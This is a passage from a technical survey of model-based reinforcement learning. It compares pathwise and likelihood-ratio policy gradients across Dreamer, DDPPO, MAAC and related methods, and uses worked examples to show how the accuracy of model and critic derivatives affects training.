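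Combining estimators requires randomness in the model or the controller, and added noise changes the problem the controller learns to solve. The weighting can also favour the wrong estimator. On Suh and colleagues' step function, the pathwise estimate is wrong but has no variance, so it gets all the weight. *Does "Do Differentiable Simulators Give Better Policy Gradients?" Give Better Policy Gradients?* (2026) discusses this bias at discontinuities. A very steep slope in a smooth learned model has much the same effect when few samples land on it.

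### Changing the model

Another option is to limit how much the model can amplify differences between its inputs. *Model-Based Reparameterization Policy Gradient Methods* (Zhang et al., 2023) does this with spectral normalisation, which rescales a network's weight matrices to limit how much they can stretch any vector. This reduced the gradient's variance over long rollouts and made the method perform comparably to or better than likelihood-ratio and other estimators. Such a model cannot reproduce steep dynamics such as impacts, though PWM later treated the smoothness as an advantage.

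Song and colleagues avoid chaining model calls. Their controller outputs a whole sequence of actions, and their model predicts all the resulting states in one call. They report better average performance than four established algorithms on simulated humanoid tasks. During training, the controller chooses the whole sequence without seeing the intermediate states, although in use it executes only the first action and then chooses again. If small changes in the first action have large effects several steps later in the environment, an accurate model must still have steep derivatives, even if it predicts every state in one call.

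### Separate horizons for states and gradients

Short rollouts also train the new controller on situations it would rarely meet, because they start from states in the replay buffer, many of which older controllers collected. Longer rollouts reach more relevant states, but they make the gradient unstable.

*Double Horizon Model-Based Policy Optimization* (Kubo, Parmas and Ishii, 2025) uses two rollouts. The first runs the current controller in the model for 20 steps from buffer states and stores the states it reaches, without computing gradients. Training then starts from these stored states and backpropagates through only five steps, with a critic at the end. Model errors can still accumulate over the first 20 steps, but the gradient does not pass through those steps.

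On ten simulated control tasks, combining the 20-step and five-step rollouts led to faster learning than using either alone. Removing the 20-step rollout slowed learning on harder tasks such as the humanoid. Removing the five-step rollout left only the critic's gradient and made learning notably worse on all ten tasks. Lengthening the gradient's horizon too far made the gradient norms explode.

Kubo and colleagues also measured the trade-off. They froze trained systems and computed gradients over 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 steps from 2,048 recorded states. On almost every task, longer horizons brought the gradient closer to the nine-step one but made it vary more between states. The first trend is partly a result of using the nine-step gradient as the reference, and this comparison does not account for errors in the model.

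The double-horizon method took 3.3 to 5.2 hours for 500,000 environment steps on five tasks. MACURA, a strong method that uses its model only to generate data, took 33 to 104 hours and learned no faster per environment step. Most of the difference in time comes from the number of updates. On the humanoid, MACURA updates the controller 20 times per environment step, while the double-horizon method updates it once.

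The long rollout needs a suitable model. Kubo and colleagues use an ensemble of eight networks the way Kurutach and colleagues do. When they added long rollouts to an older system with a single deterministic network, the critic's errors exploded and performance fell. They suspect that a single network repeats the same error at every step, whereas the errors of randomly chosen networks partly cancel.

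## Dreamer and imagined latent rollouts

A short rollout keeps the gradient usable but leaves out rewards that come after it ends. Dreamer, a family of systems that Danijar Hafner and colleagues have developed since 2019, adds a critic to account for those rewards. It learns from images but runs its rollouts in a small learned state, without predicting images. The first Dreamer trained its controller by backpropagating through the world model. Later versions stopped using this gradient, first for discrete actions and then for all actions. However, the only comparison on continuous actions that the Dreamer papers report favoured backpropagation, so the change is not clear evidence against the method.

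### Predicting without images

A 64 by 64 pixel colour image consists of 12,288 numbers, most of them irrelevant to the task. A latent dynamics model compresses each image into a much shorter list of numbers, the latent state, and predicts the next latent state from the current one and the action. Rollouts then need little memory, so thousands fit on one graphics card.

The first three versions of Dreamer use a design called the recurrent state-space model. It comes from PlaNet, a system that *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels* (2018) introduced and that planned its actions at run time instead of training a controller. The latent state sₜ has a deterministic part hₜ and a random part zₜ. Each step works as follows:

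1. A recurrent network computes hₜ from hₜ₋₁, zₜ₋₁ and the action uₜ₋₁.
2. An encoder receives hₜ and the new image oₜ, and outputs a probability distribution for zₜ.
3. A predictor receives only hₜ and outputs its own distribution for zₜ.
4. Further networks use hₜ and zₜ to estimate the reward and to reconstruct the image.

While the model trains on recorded data, the encoder produces zₜ. An imagined rollout has no images, so the predictor produces zₜ and the program skips reconstruction.

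The deterministic part acts as memory, as in Schmidhuber's recurrent model. The random part represents what the past does not determine. If an enemy in a game may turn left or right, the model can sample one of the two, whereas a deterministic model would tend to predict their average.

### The loss terms

For each recorded step, the model's loss is

−ln p(oₜ | sₜ) − ln p(rₜ | sₜ) + β KL(encoder ‖ predictor).

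The first two terms penalise the model for giving a low probability to the recorded image and reward. If the model's distributions for the image and reward are normal with a fixed standard deviation, these terms amount to squared errors. The third term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the encoder's distribution is from the predictor's. For two normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, it is half the squared distance between their means.

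The third term trains the predictor to anticipate what the encoder will extract from the next image, and discourages the encoder from storing unpredictable details. The second effect is harmful early in training because it pulls the encoder towards an untrained predictor. The first Dreamer therefore ignored the divergence whenever it fell below 3 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). DreamerV2 gave 80% of the weight to moving the predictor and 20% to moving the encoder. On Atari video games, this "KL balancing" raised the score on 44 of 55 games and lowered it on 6. DreamerV3 used both methods, with a threshold of 1 nat.

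The reward network helps train the world model, and it also provides the slope of the reward, r′(sₜ), which the backward pass needs. The environment returns only the reward's value. But predicting rewards is not enough to shape a useful latent state. In *Dream to Control* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2019), models that learned only from rewards did not solve the tasks. Reconstructing images worked best on most tasks, while a contrastive objective, which trains the model to match each latent state to its own image among others, solved about half.

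The DreamerV2 paper, *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models* (Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues, 2020), tested the same question by blocking one signal at a time. Scores fell on 51 of the 55 games without the image signal, while removing the reward signal lowered scores on 22 games and raised them on 15. Relying on images is a weakness when the important object is small. DreamerV2 did badly at Video Pinball, and Hafner and colleagues suspect the reason is that the ball occupies a single pixel and hardly affects the reconstruction error.

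### Fifteen steps and a critic

The first Dreamer starts with five episodes of random actions. It then alternates between 100 training updates and one new episode. Each update draws 50 recorded sequences of 50 steps, fits the world model to them, and starts an imagined rollout of 15 steps from each of the resulting 2,500 latent states. The world model stays fixed while the controller, or actor, learns.

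The actor outputs a mean μ and a spread σ. The action is μ + σε, as in the pathwise estimator, passed through tanh to keep it within its limits. The random part of the latent state is also a mean plus scaled noise, so the backward recursion from the first section applies, with the Jacobians Aₜ and Bₜ now taken from the latent model. The environment has no latent state, so it has no corresponding Jacobians. Any test of their accuracy has to compare something that the model and the environment share, such as how the return changes when an action changes.

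Fifteen steps cover only a small part of the objective. The first Dreamer uses a discount factor γ of 0.99, so if every step gave the same reward, 86% of the discounted return would lie beyond the fifteenth step. The critic v(s) estimates this remainder. The return from a state can then be estimated by adding up n predicted rewards and using the critic for the rest:

Vⁿ = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁ + γⁿv(sₙ).

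A small n relies heavily on the critic, which is wrong early in training. A large n relies on a long chain of model predictions. Dreamer averages over all of them, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each extra step. The result, called the λ-return, is easiest to compute backwards from the end of the rollout, where it equals v(s_H):

Vᵗ = rₜ + γ[(1 − λ)v(sₜ₊₁) + λVᵗ⁺¹],

where Vᵗ is the λ-return from step t. With λ = 0.95 and a horizon of 15, the one-step estimate gets 5% of the weight and the 15-step estimate gets 49%. The critic trains by regression on the λ-returns, and the actor trains to maximise their sum over the rollout.

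The one-number system from the first section shows to what extent a critic can replace a long horizon. Suppose we now sum the cost over infinitely many steps, without a discount. At θ = 0.4 the distance shrinks by a factor of 0.8 at every step, so the total cost from s = 1 is 0.64 + 0.41 + 0.26 + … = 1.78, and its derivative with respect to θ is −6.17. A two-step rollout without a critic gives a derivative of −1.82, less than a third of that. A perfect critic would return 1.78s² for any state s. Adding this value at the end of the two-step rollout changes the derivative to −3.64.

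The remainder is missing because the critic treats the controller's later behaviour as fixed, so it includes the benefit of ending the rollout closer to the target but not of pushing harder afterwards. Rollouts from later states supply the missing part. Repeating the calculation from s₂, s₄, s₆ and so on, and adding up the results, gives the exact derivative, −6.17, even though no gradient passes through more than two steps. Dreamer achieves a similar effect by starting a rollout from every recorded state, except that some of those states come from older controllers.

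The example depends on the critic's slope being accurate. The critic is trained on values, but the backward pass starts from its derivative. If a critic returned 1.78s² + 0.01 sin(100s), its value would never be wrong by more than 0.01, but its slope at s₂ could be wrong by up to 44%. Like a learned model, a learned critic can have accurate outputs and inaccurate derivatives. SHAC later used the same kind of critic with a physics simulator in place of the learned model.

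### The first results

Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer on 20 simulated control tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with only images as input. The tasks included balancing, hopping and walking. Each step gives a reward between 0 and 1 and an episode lasts 1,000 steps, so the maximum score is 1,000.

| System | How it chooses actions | Environment steps | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer | Actor trained through the model, with a critic | 5 million | 823 |
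| PlaNet | Plans in the same kind of model, without a critic | 5 million | 332 |
| D4PG | Actor trained without a model | 100 million | 786 |

Dreamer took about 3 hours of computation per million steps, compared with 11 for PlaNet. These results are now mainly of historical interest. By 2025, researchers were comparing methods on the same benchmark suite after one million steps.

PlaNet and Dreamer learn the same world model, so the performance gap between them comes from how they use it. Part of that gap comes from Dreamer's critic. Hafner and colleagues trained an actor through the model without a critic for comparison. At a horizon of 20 steps, Dreamer beat both this actor and PlaNet on 16 of the 20 tasks and tied on the other four. PlaNet and the actor without a critic did well on tasks that need only quick reactions, such as walking, but failed on tasks such as hopping and swinging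 up a two-link pendulum, where the reward comes long after the actions that lead to it. With the critic, the results also depended much less on rollout length.

Kurutach and colleagues found backpropagation through a learned model very unstable over 100 or 200 steps. Dreamer's success over 15 steps suggests that much of this instability came from the length of the gradient path, but the comparison is loose because the two systems also differ in their models, tasks and amount of data. The main experiments in *Dream to Control* did not train the same actor with a likelihood-ratio gradient, so they show that the pathwise gradient can work over 15 steps, but not that it was necessary.

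### Discrete latents and straight-through gradients

DreamerV2 replaced the normal distribution in the latent state with 32 categorical variables with 32 possible values each. Categorical latents scored higher than normally distributed ones on 42 Atari games and lower on 8. Hafner and colleagues write that they do not know why. They suggest, among other explanations, that categories may suit abrupt changes, such as entering a new room, and that several categories can represent several possible futures, while a normal distribution has a single peak.

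A categorical sample has no useful derivative with respect to its probabilities, because a slight change in them usually leaves the sample the same and occasionally makes it jump to a different value. DreamerV2 uses the straight-through estimator, which passes the actual sample forward but treats it as the probabilities in the backward pass. In code, one line adds the probabilities to the sample and subtracts a copy of the probabilities through which no gradient flows.

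The straight-through estimator is biased. Suppose z is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, and a network computes the return as z². The average return is p, so its true derivative with respect to p is 1. The straight-through estimate is the slope of z² at the sample, which is 2 when z = 1 and 0 when z = 0, so its average is 2p. This is correct at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.1 it is 0.2, a fifth of the true value. The estimate would be exactly right if the network computed the return as z instead, but no data could distinguish the two functions because they are equal at 0 and 1.

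The likelihood-ratio estimate in the same example is 1/p when z = 1 and 0 otherwise, which averages to exactly 1. At p = 0.1 it has a standard deviation of 3, compared with 0.6 for the straight-through estimate. DreamerV2's designers had to choose between these two kinds of error, and their actor can use a mixture:

ρ × (likelihood-ratio gradient) + (1 − ρ) × (gradient through the dynamics).

An extra term rewards the actor for keeping its choices random, which encourages exploration. Hafner and colleagues expected learning to be faster at first with the gradient through the dynamics, but to reach a better final result with the likelihood-ratio gradient.

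### A different estimator for each kind of task

On Atari, where actions are discrete, Hafner and colleagues used a slightly earlier version of the system to compare the mixture with each gradient alone.

| Gradient for the actor | Better than the mixture | Worse | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood-ratio only | 18 games | 24 games | 13 games |
| Straight-through only | 5 games | 44 games | 6 games |

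With straight-through gradients alone, the median score across games fell from 1.64 times that of a professional player to 0.69 times, which Hafner and colleagues attribute to the estimator's bias. Mixing straight-through and likelihood-ratio gradients helped substantially on two games, *James Bond* and *Seaquest*, but they judged the overall benefit marginal and used only the likelihood-ratio gradient (ρ = 1) for their main Atari results. The final system reached a median of 2.15 times the professional's score after 200 million frames, against 1.47 for Rainbow, a leading model-free algorithm. It was the first agent to reach human-level performance on this benchmark by learning entirely inside a separately trained world model.

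For continuous actions, by contrast, Hafner and colleagues found that backpropagation through the dynamics worked "substantially better", so they set ρ = 0. With this setting, DreamerV2 learned from images alone to make a simulated humanoid with 21 action dimensions stand up and walk. They believe this was the first published solution of that task.

The humanoid experiment also helps explain the problem on Atari. To adapt the system to continuous actions, Hafner and colleagues changed the actor's output distribution and two loss settings, and they mention no change to the latent state. If the latents were still categorical, the gradient passed through a straight-through step at every model transition and still beat the likelihood-ratio gradient. That would make the discrete actions or the games' abrupt dynamics more likely causes than the discrete latents. No experiment in the paper separates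 these two causes.

### DreamerV3 and the missing explanation

DreamerV3 is designed to solve very different tasks with one fixed set of settings. Rewards may differ in size by a factor of thousands between tasks, so it compresses large numbers with the function sign(x) ln(|x| + 1), which turns 1,000 into 6.9 and leaves numbers near zero almost unchanged. It also divides returns by the distance between their 5th and 95th percentiles, but only if that distance exceeds 1. Returns between 0 and 10,000 shrink to roughly 0 to 1, while tiny returns, which may be mostly noise, stay as they are.

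The published versions of the system differ in how the actor learns. The first preprint, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), follows DreamerV2 and uses the pathwise gradient for continuous actions and the likelihood-ratio gradient for discrete ones. A 2024 revision of that preprint and the *Nature* article, *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), use the likelihood-ratio gradient for both.

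| Version | Latent state | Continuous actions | Discrete actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dreamer (2019) | Normal | Pathwise | Straight-through |
| DreamerV2 (2020) | Categorical | Pathwise | Likelihood-ratio |
| DreamerV3, first preprint (2023) | Categorical | Pathwise | Likelihood-ratio |
| DreamerV3, revision (2024) and *Nature* (2025) | Categorical | Likelihood-ratio | Likelihood-ratio |

In the final version, the actor's gradient at each imagined step is

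(Vᵗ − v(sₜ)) / max(1, S) × d log π(uₜ | sₜ)/dθ,

where S is the percentile range and π(uₜ | sₜ) is the probability the actor gave to the action it took. The critic now supplies a baseline and the value at the end of the rollout, and its slope no longer matters. The model's Jacobians do not appear either. The final DreamerV3 still uses backpropagation to fit its world model, but it trains the controller on imagined data in the way that RWM does with PPO.

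Neither the revision nor the article gives a reason for the change of estimator. Both list what is new in DreamerV3, including the normalisation, network architecture, optimiser and replay buffer, but neither lists the estimator. Their ablations on 14 tasks remove the robustness techniques one at a time, and block either the image signal or the reward and value signals from shaping the latent state, but do not compare estimators.

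The benchmark results do not show which gradient works better. The first preprint used the pathwise gradient and reported the best results to date on 20 image-based control tasks. The *Nature* version used the likelihood-ratio gradient and also reported the best results to date, against newer competitors. But Hafner and colleagues had also changed the recurrent network, doubled the weight of the loss term that trains the predictor, and begun to train the critic on recorded sequences as well as imagined ones. Any of these changes could have raised or lowered the scores.

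DreamerV3 is best known as the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game *Minecraft* from scratch, without human demonstrations or a sequence of easier tasks. In the later version of the paper, all ten training runs found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, although by the end only 0.4% of episodes produced one. This result has little bearing on pathwise gradients. Minecraft's actions are discrete, so even the first preprint used the likelihood-ratio gradient for this task.

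### Plausible reasons for the switch

Using a single estimator for all tasks fits the aim of a system that needs no adjustment. Return normalisation may be another reason for this choice. In the likelihood-ratio gradient, the normalised return multiplies a quantity that depends only on the actor, so rescaling the reward cannot make the update much larger. The pathwise gradient contains the slope of the return with respect to the action, which can be very large in a steep model even if all returns lie between 0 and 1. This variation in gradient size makes it harder to find fixed settings.

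The likelihood-ratio estimator's main drawback is that it is noisy and so needs many rollouts. This matters little in Dreamer because the rollouts are imagined. DreamerV2 trained each Atari controller on 468 billion imagined states and only 50 million real inputs. Running so many rollouts would be prohibitive on a real robot but may be acceptable when a graphics card runs 2,500 of them at a time.

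Even if these explanations are correct, the pathwise gradient could still be as good as the likelihood-ratio gradient, or better, for continuous control. The Atari comparison is good evidence against relying on straight-through gradients alone for discrete actions. For continuous actions, DreamerV3 shows that the likelihood-ratio gradient is sufficient over 15 steps with a critic, normalised returns and plenty of imagined data. Testing whether it is better than the pathwise gradient would require training the same DreamerV3 model with each estimator, and tuning the learning rate and exploration bonus separately for each. The test should also cover settings where imagined data are scarce or actions have many dimensions, because low variance matters more there. SuperMimic and BlinkMimic returned to pathwise gradients in 2026 for humanoid robots, which have many action dimensions.

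### Dreamer 4

Dreamer 4, described in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025), needs more computation to generate imagined data than earlier versions did. A tokenizer compresses video frames into continuous latent representations, and a large transformer predicts the next ones from past frames and actions. The transformer is a diffusion model, so it makes each prediction by removing noise from a random starting point over several passes. Its training objective, shortcut forcing, is designed to keep the number of passes small and to stop errors from accumulating over time.

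Later revisions of *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describe how Dreamer 4 trains. Its world model learns from 2,500 hours of recorded *Minecraft* play, labelled with keyboard and mouse actions but not with rewards. The controller first learns to imitate the players and then improves inside the model with an actor and a critic, using rewards that another network has learned to predict. It never plays the real game during training. Dreamer 4 was the first agent to obtain diamonds in *Minecraft* purely from such offline data. Because no new data can correct the model, training depends on the model being accurate wherever the controller goes. Imitating human play first probably helps, because it keeps the early rollouts close to the recordings.

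Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026), in *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, classify Dreamer 4 among the systems that rely on zeroth-order gradients. They say the reason for avoiding first-order gradients is that differentiating through diffusion models of this size takes a lot of computation and is often infeasible. A backward pass would have to go through every denoising pass of every imagined step. But they also object to the zeroth-order approach because it needs a great many rollouts from a slow model.

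Both estimators therefore need a lot of compute with a model like Dreamer 4's, though both were practical with the small models of earlier versions. Amigo and colleagues avoid choosing between them with an extension of DMO that runs the large model forwards and takes the derivatives from a small recurrent state-space model like DreamerV3's. The small model does not need to predict far ahead, but its derivatives have to be good enough to train a controller, and none of the ablations in the Dreamer papers measures the accuracy of such derivatives.

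## DDPPO and the accuracy of derivatives

The systems described so far fit their world models by comparing predictions with recorded data, which does not guarantee that the derivatives used in backpropagation are accurate. To address this, *Gradient Information Matters in Policy Optimization by Back-propagating through Model* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2022) introduced DDPPO (directional derivative projection policy optimization), which also checks the model's derivatives.

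### A small error with a steep slope

Chen uses an example to show that a small prediction error does not imply a small gradient error. In the example, a learned model equals the true dynamics plus a ripple, ε sin(z/ε²), where z is one of the inputs. The ripple changes the predictions by at most ε. Its slope is cos(z/ε²)/ε, so it changes the derivatives by up to 1/ε, which grows as ε shrinks. With ε = 0.01, every prediction is within 0.01 of the truth, but a derivative can be wrong by 100.

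In the one-number system, s′ = s + 0.5u, a ripple of this size on the action changes the derivative with respect to u from 0.5 to anything between −99.5 and 100.5. Each ripple is about 0.0006 wide, so the derivative depends on the fourth decimal place of the action, which makes the gradient useless for choosing an update.

Ordinary training rarely produces such an extreme model because trained models are usually smooth. Opat (2026), in *Open-DiffLoco*, a framework for training walking robots, notes that prediction error limits derivative error if the error's curvature is also limited. In one dimension, an error that never exceeds 0.01 and has a second derivative of at most 1 has a slope of at most about 0.14. The ripple can be much steeper because its second derivative reaches a million.

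The limit on the derivative error is weaker than it may look. The error falls only with the square root of the prediction error, so making the derivatives ten times more accurate can require predictions a hundred times more accurate. In addition, the curvature condition applies to the difference between the model and the environment. When a robot's foot hits the ground, the environment's dynamics curve sharply, and that curvature remains in the difference even if the model is smooth.

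### How derivative errors add up

A gradient depends on the Jacobians at every step of a rollout. To see how their errors combine, recall that the sensitivity of the state to the controller's parameters follows xₜ₊₁ = Mₜxₜ + BₜPₜ, where Mₜ = Aₜ + BₜKₜ. The same recursion holds inside the model. With hats for its quantities,

x̂ₜ₊₁ = M̂ₜx̂ₜ + B̂ₜP̂ₜ.

Let eₜ = x̂ₜ − xₜ be the error in the sensitivity, and let Δ stand for the model's value minus the environment's. Subtracting the two recursions gives

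eₜ₊₁ = M̂ₜeₜ + ΔMₜxₜ + ΔBₜPₜ + B̂ₜΔPₜ.

Both rollouts start from the same state with zero sensitivity, so e₀ = 0. Applying the recursion repeatedly then gives Chen's formula:

eₜ = the sum over all k < t of M̂ₜ₋₁…M̂ₖ₊₁ [ΔMₖxₖ + ΔBₖPₖ + B̂ₖΔPₖ].

Each step adds three errors, which the model's own dynamics carry forward to step t. ΔM and ΔB are errors in the Jacobians. ΔP arises because the controller's output depends differently on its parameters in the state the model has reached.

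The one-number system shows the sizes involved. With a coefficient of 0.4 instead of 0.5 and θ = 0.4, M̂ is 0.84 instead of 0.8. The true sensitivity after two steps is −0.8 and the model's is −0.672, an error of 0.128. It is made up as follows:

| Source of the error | From step 0 | From step 1 |
|---|---|---|
| State Jacobian, ΔM·x | 0 | −0.020 |
| Action Jacobian, ΔB·P | 0.084 | 0.080 |
| Different states, B̂·ΔP | 0 | −0.016 |

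The wrong action coefficient causes most of the error. The 0.084 entry started as 0.1, and the model's factor of 0.84 reduced it on the way to step 2. The other two sources of error have the opposite sign, so this model's gradient is closer to the true one than its coefficient would suggest.

The formula also accounts for Chen's counterexample from the first section, in which every prediction is too high by one. ΔM and ΔB are zero, but the model predicts a first state of 2 instead of 1. With the controller u = θs, P is the state, so ΔP₁ = 1 and the sensitivity of the second state is wrong by 1.

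An accurate gradient thus needs accurate Jacobians along the controller's own rollouts, which must pass through roughly the right states. Errors elsewhere in the state space don't affect the gradient. Even along the rollout, an error in M matters only in directions where the state is already sensitive to the parameters, so it is harmless at step 0, where x₀ = 0. The products of M̂ must also stay moderate, or small early errors will grow large over the rollout. The reward's slope must be accurate at the states the model visits, because the gradient multiplies each sensitivity by that slope.

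### MAAC and its improvement bound

Clavera, Fu and Abbeel (2020), in *Model-Augmented Actor-Critic*, built an algorithm, MAAC, around this view of the problem. Like Dreamer, it backpropagates through a short imagined rollout with a critic at the end, but it works on the state instead of images. The controller maximises

r(s₀) + γr(s₁) + … + γᴴ⁻¹r(s_H₋₁) + γᴴQ(s_H, u_H),

where Q is a critic that takes both a state and an action. At H = 0 the gradient comes entirely from the critic, as in many model-free methods. A larger H relies more on the world model, which is an ensemble of networks.

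The accompanying theory measures errors in derivatives instead of predictions. Let ε_f be the largest error in the model's derivatives along the rollout and ε_Q the error in the critic's derivative at its end. Clavera and colleagues bound the error in the policy gradient by c₁(H)ε_f + c₂(H)ε_Q. From this they derive a bound on the return after an update:

return after a step along the learned gradient ≥ return after a step along the true gradient − C(c₁(H)ε_f + c₂(H)ε_Q),

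where C grows with the step size and the largest possible reward. They call the result monotonic improvement, but it compares two new controllers. The new controller is sure to beat the old one only if the true gradient step gains more than the subtracted term.

The proof also wrongly attributes the whole difference between the model's and the environment's action sensitivities to the difference in state sensitivities, leaving out ΔP. In Chen's counterexample, ε_f is zero and the reward rises in proportion to the state, but the gradient is still wrong. A correct bound needs an additional term for the distance between the model's states and the real ones.

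The bound also doesn't help in choosing a horizon. The factor on the critic's error is c₂(H) = (γK)ᴴ, where K is a constant above 1 that limits how fast sensitivities grow. If γK exceeds 1, as with γ = 0.99 and K = 1.1, both terms of the bound grow with H, so it is lowest at H = 0. But Clavera and colleagues, who treat H as a setting to tune, found that setting it to 0 caused a severe drop in performance, more than removing any other component they tested.

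They also measured the gradient error directly on a double integrator, a mass pushed along a line, for which the true gradient has a formula. As H increased, the error first fell, because discounting reduced the weight of the critic's error, and then rose as model errors accumulated. The error was lower when they used the true dynamics instead of the learned ones.

MAAC learned a near-optimal controller for a simulated two-legged "half-cheetah" in just over 50 runs, while earlier model-based methods needed at least twice as many. On a four-legged "ant" it came close to the best performance within 150 runs. These results support backpropagating through a model over a short horizon. They are weaker evidence on whether the model's derivatives could be better, because MAAC trains its model to predict well, as is usual.

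Zhang et al. later derived a more useful rule for the horizon, assuming that neither the dynamics, the model nor the controller amplifies differences between states. Under this assumption, the best horizon is roughly proportional to ε_v/(ε_f + ε_v), where ε_v measures the error in the critic's derivative, so it is longer with a better model and shorter with a better critic. Real robots often violate the assumption, and Zhang et al. expect that choosing the horizon will then take trial and error.

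### How DDPPO fits derivatives

Predicting next states and having accurate derivatives place different requirements on a network, so DDPPO trains a separate model for each. The prediction model generates the imagined rollout, and the gradient model supplies the Jacobians for the backward pass. In the sensitivity formula, the prediction model controls ΔP through the accuracy of the states, while the gradient model controls ΔM and ΔB. Thrun and colleagues divided the work in much the same way in 1990, but they did not fit their second model to derivatives.

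The recorded data contain no Jacobians to fit, but they do contain pairs of similar transitions. Take a recorded state and action (s, u) with next state s′, and a nearby pair (s*, u*) with next state s*′. If the two are close together, the true Jacobians nearly satisfy

A(s* − s) + B(u* − u) = s*′ − s′.

The left side is the directional derivative along the line from one point to the other, multiplied by the distance between them. The directional-derivative loss penalises the squared difference between the two sides, using the gradient model's Jacobians for A and B.

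In the one-number system, suppose the data contain two transitions from s = 1. The action −0.4 leads to 0.8, and the action −0.5 leads to 0.75. The loss is smallest when the coefficient B satisfies −0.1B = −0.05, so B = 0.5. A model with the ripple would predict both next states to within 0.01 but could still have a derivative of 100 at the first point. Its directional derivative would then be −10 instead of −0.05, and the loss would be very large.

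Li and colleagues motivate the method with a convergence analysis, which shows that error in the model's gradient affects how well policy optimisation converges. For example, in the one-number system with the coefficient 0.4, training stops at θ = 2.5, where the true derivative is 0.28 but the model's is zero, so more updates do not help.

Zhang et al. give an explicit version of such a result, a bound on the smallest squared gradient reached in T updates. The bound contains terms proportional to S/√T and S²/T, where S is the sum of the gradient biases over those updates, so it goes to zero only if S grows more slowly than √T. The bias therefore has to shrink faster than 1/√t as the number t of updates grows. If the model stops improving early, this condition fails no matter how many updates follow.

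Li and colleagues report that DDPPO needed fewer samples on benchmark control tasks than the methods they compared it with, and reached comparable or better performance. Zhang et al. dispute parts of the theory. They object that Li and colleagues make strong assumptions about the chained gradient and ignore errors in the critic, which in effect reduces a rollout of several steps to one step.

They also doubt that the loss is needed. If the model class is not too complex, they argue, its derivative error can be bounded by finite differences, which are slopes computed from nearby predictions, so ordinary training already controls it. This limit on complexity is the same kind of condition as Opat's limit on curvature. When Zhang et al. tested the directional-derivative loss, it sped up learning on a simulated two-legged walker, which suggests that ordinary training had left the derivatives less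 accurate than would have been useful, at least on that task. However, the method needed a lot of computation to find each point's nearest neighbours.

### Wrong signs and on-policy corrections

The sign of a derivative matters more than its size because it determines whether a parameter should go up or down. Fröhlich and colleagues studied the sign in a system much like the one-number example, with a linear controller, linear dynamics and a bell-shaped reward for being near zero. They varied the controller's parameter and the model's error in the action coefficient, and compared the model's gradient with the true one. Even small model errors could give the gradient the wrong sign.

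In the one-number system, a model error can reverse the sign of the gradient near the optimum. At θ = 2.2 the controller pushes too hard, and the object lands at −0.1. A model with the coefficient 0.4 underestimates the push and predicts that the object stops short, at 0.12. The true derivative of the cost is +0.10, but the model's is −0.10, so training makes the controller push even harder. With a coefficient of 0.49, an error of only 2%, the sign is wrong for θ between 2 and about 2.04. The harm is limited here because the gradient is small wherever a small error can reverse its sign. Errors can do more harm with longer rollouts and unstable controllers.

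Fröhlich and colleagues' remedy, called on-policy corrections, starts from recorded transitions and uses the model only to predict how they would change:

next state = recorded next state + f̂(s, u) − f̂(recorded s, recorded u).

If the controller repeats the recorded actions, the two model terms cancel and the rollout reproduces the recording exactly, however inaccurate the model is. If the actions differ, the model supplies only the resulting change from the recording. In the example at θ = 2.2, the corrected rollout lands at −0.1, as the real object does, and its derivative, +0.08, has the right sign.

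The correction is a constant, so its derivative is zero. Differentiating the corrected rollout at the controller that collected the data gives the model's Jacobians at the real states. Jordan and Rumelhart's performance error uses the same combination, which removes the ΔP term from the sensitivity formula but leaves the ΔM and ΔB terms.

For a deterministic controller, the predicted return converges to the true one as the number of recorded runs grows, whatever the model's errors. For a random controller, Fröhlich and colleagues' bound on the remaining error can grow exponentially with the length of the run. The method also suits only gradual changes to the controller, because the recordings become less relevant as it changes. It assumes that the environment's noise is similar in different states.

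The correction made little difference on four control tasks in the simulator MuJoCo. On the same tasks in another simulator, PyBullet, the uncorrected method barely learned, while the corrected one learned good controllers from little data. The controllers learned from imagined transitions without differentiating through the model. The results therefore show that corrected rollouts are better training data, while the evidence about gradient signs comes from the one-dimensional example.

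### Fitting what the controller needs

A designer can fit the model to its purpose instead of making every derivative accurate. A small network cannot model everything equally well, and a loss that counts all errors alike may use the network's capacity on details that do not affect the controller. D'Oro, Metelli and colleagues (2020) point out in *Gradient-Aware Model-Based Policy Search* that ignoring how the agent will use a model can lead to poor estimates when no model in the chosen class is exactly right. They therefore weight each recorded transition by its importance for the current controller's gradient.

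*Policy-Aware Model Learning for Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) trains the model to minimize the distance between the policy gradient computed with the model and the one computed with the environment's dynamics. The model may therefore predict badly in ways that leave the gradient unchanged. This approach uses the model to generate samples for the gradient, so the loss improves the predictions that affect the policy gradient and does not compare Jacobians.

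*Value Gradient Weighted Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Voelcker, Liao and colleagues, 2022) weights the model's prediction errors by the slope of the critic. If the critic's value changes steeply with a robot's tilt and hardly at all with its position on the floor, errors in predicted tilt are penalized much more than errors in predicted position.

All three methods make the model depend on the current controller or critic, so the model needs refitting as these improve. A transition that is unimportant for the current controller may matter to a later one. The weights that Voelcker and colleagues use also depend on the critic's slope, which is a learned derivative.

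### The critic's slope

The Dreamer example showed that a critic with accurate values can have an inaccurate slope. Opat proves that the error in the slope can grow without limit while the error in the value goes to zero.

His answer, Jacobian-Augmented Value Estimation (JAVE), trains the critic on slopes as well as values. The value of a state equals the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state. Differentiating both sides gives an equation for the slope. In the one-number system, with a cost of s′² and no discount, it is

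V′(s) = (2s′ + V′(s′)) × ds′/ds.

The critic's loss is the usual error in the value plus the squared difference between the two sides. Opat builds this into SHAC, which uses a physics simulator instead of a learned model.

The equation requires the derivative of the next state with respect to the current one. A simulator can provide derivatives of its internal state, but the critic receives a list of observations from which that state cannot be fully recovered. Opat therefore trains a small dynamics model on the observations and differentiates it. This moves the problem of inaccurate derivatives from the critic to the model, since the model is trained only to predict. He argues that this is worthwhile because a single step of dynamics is more likely to have limited curvature than a value that sums many future steps.

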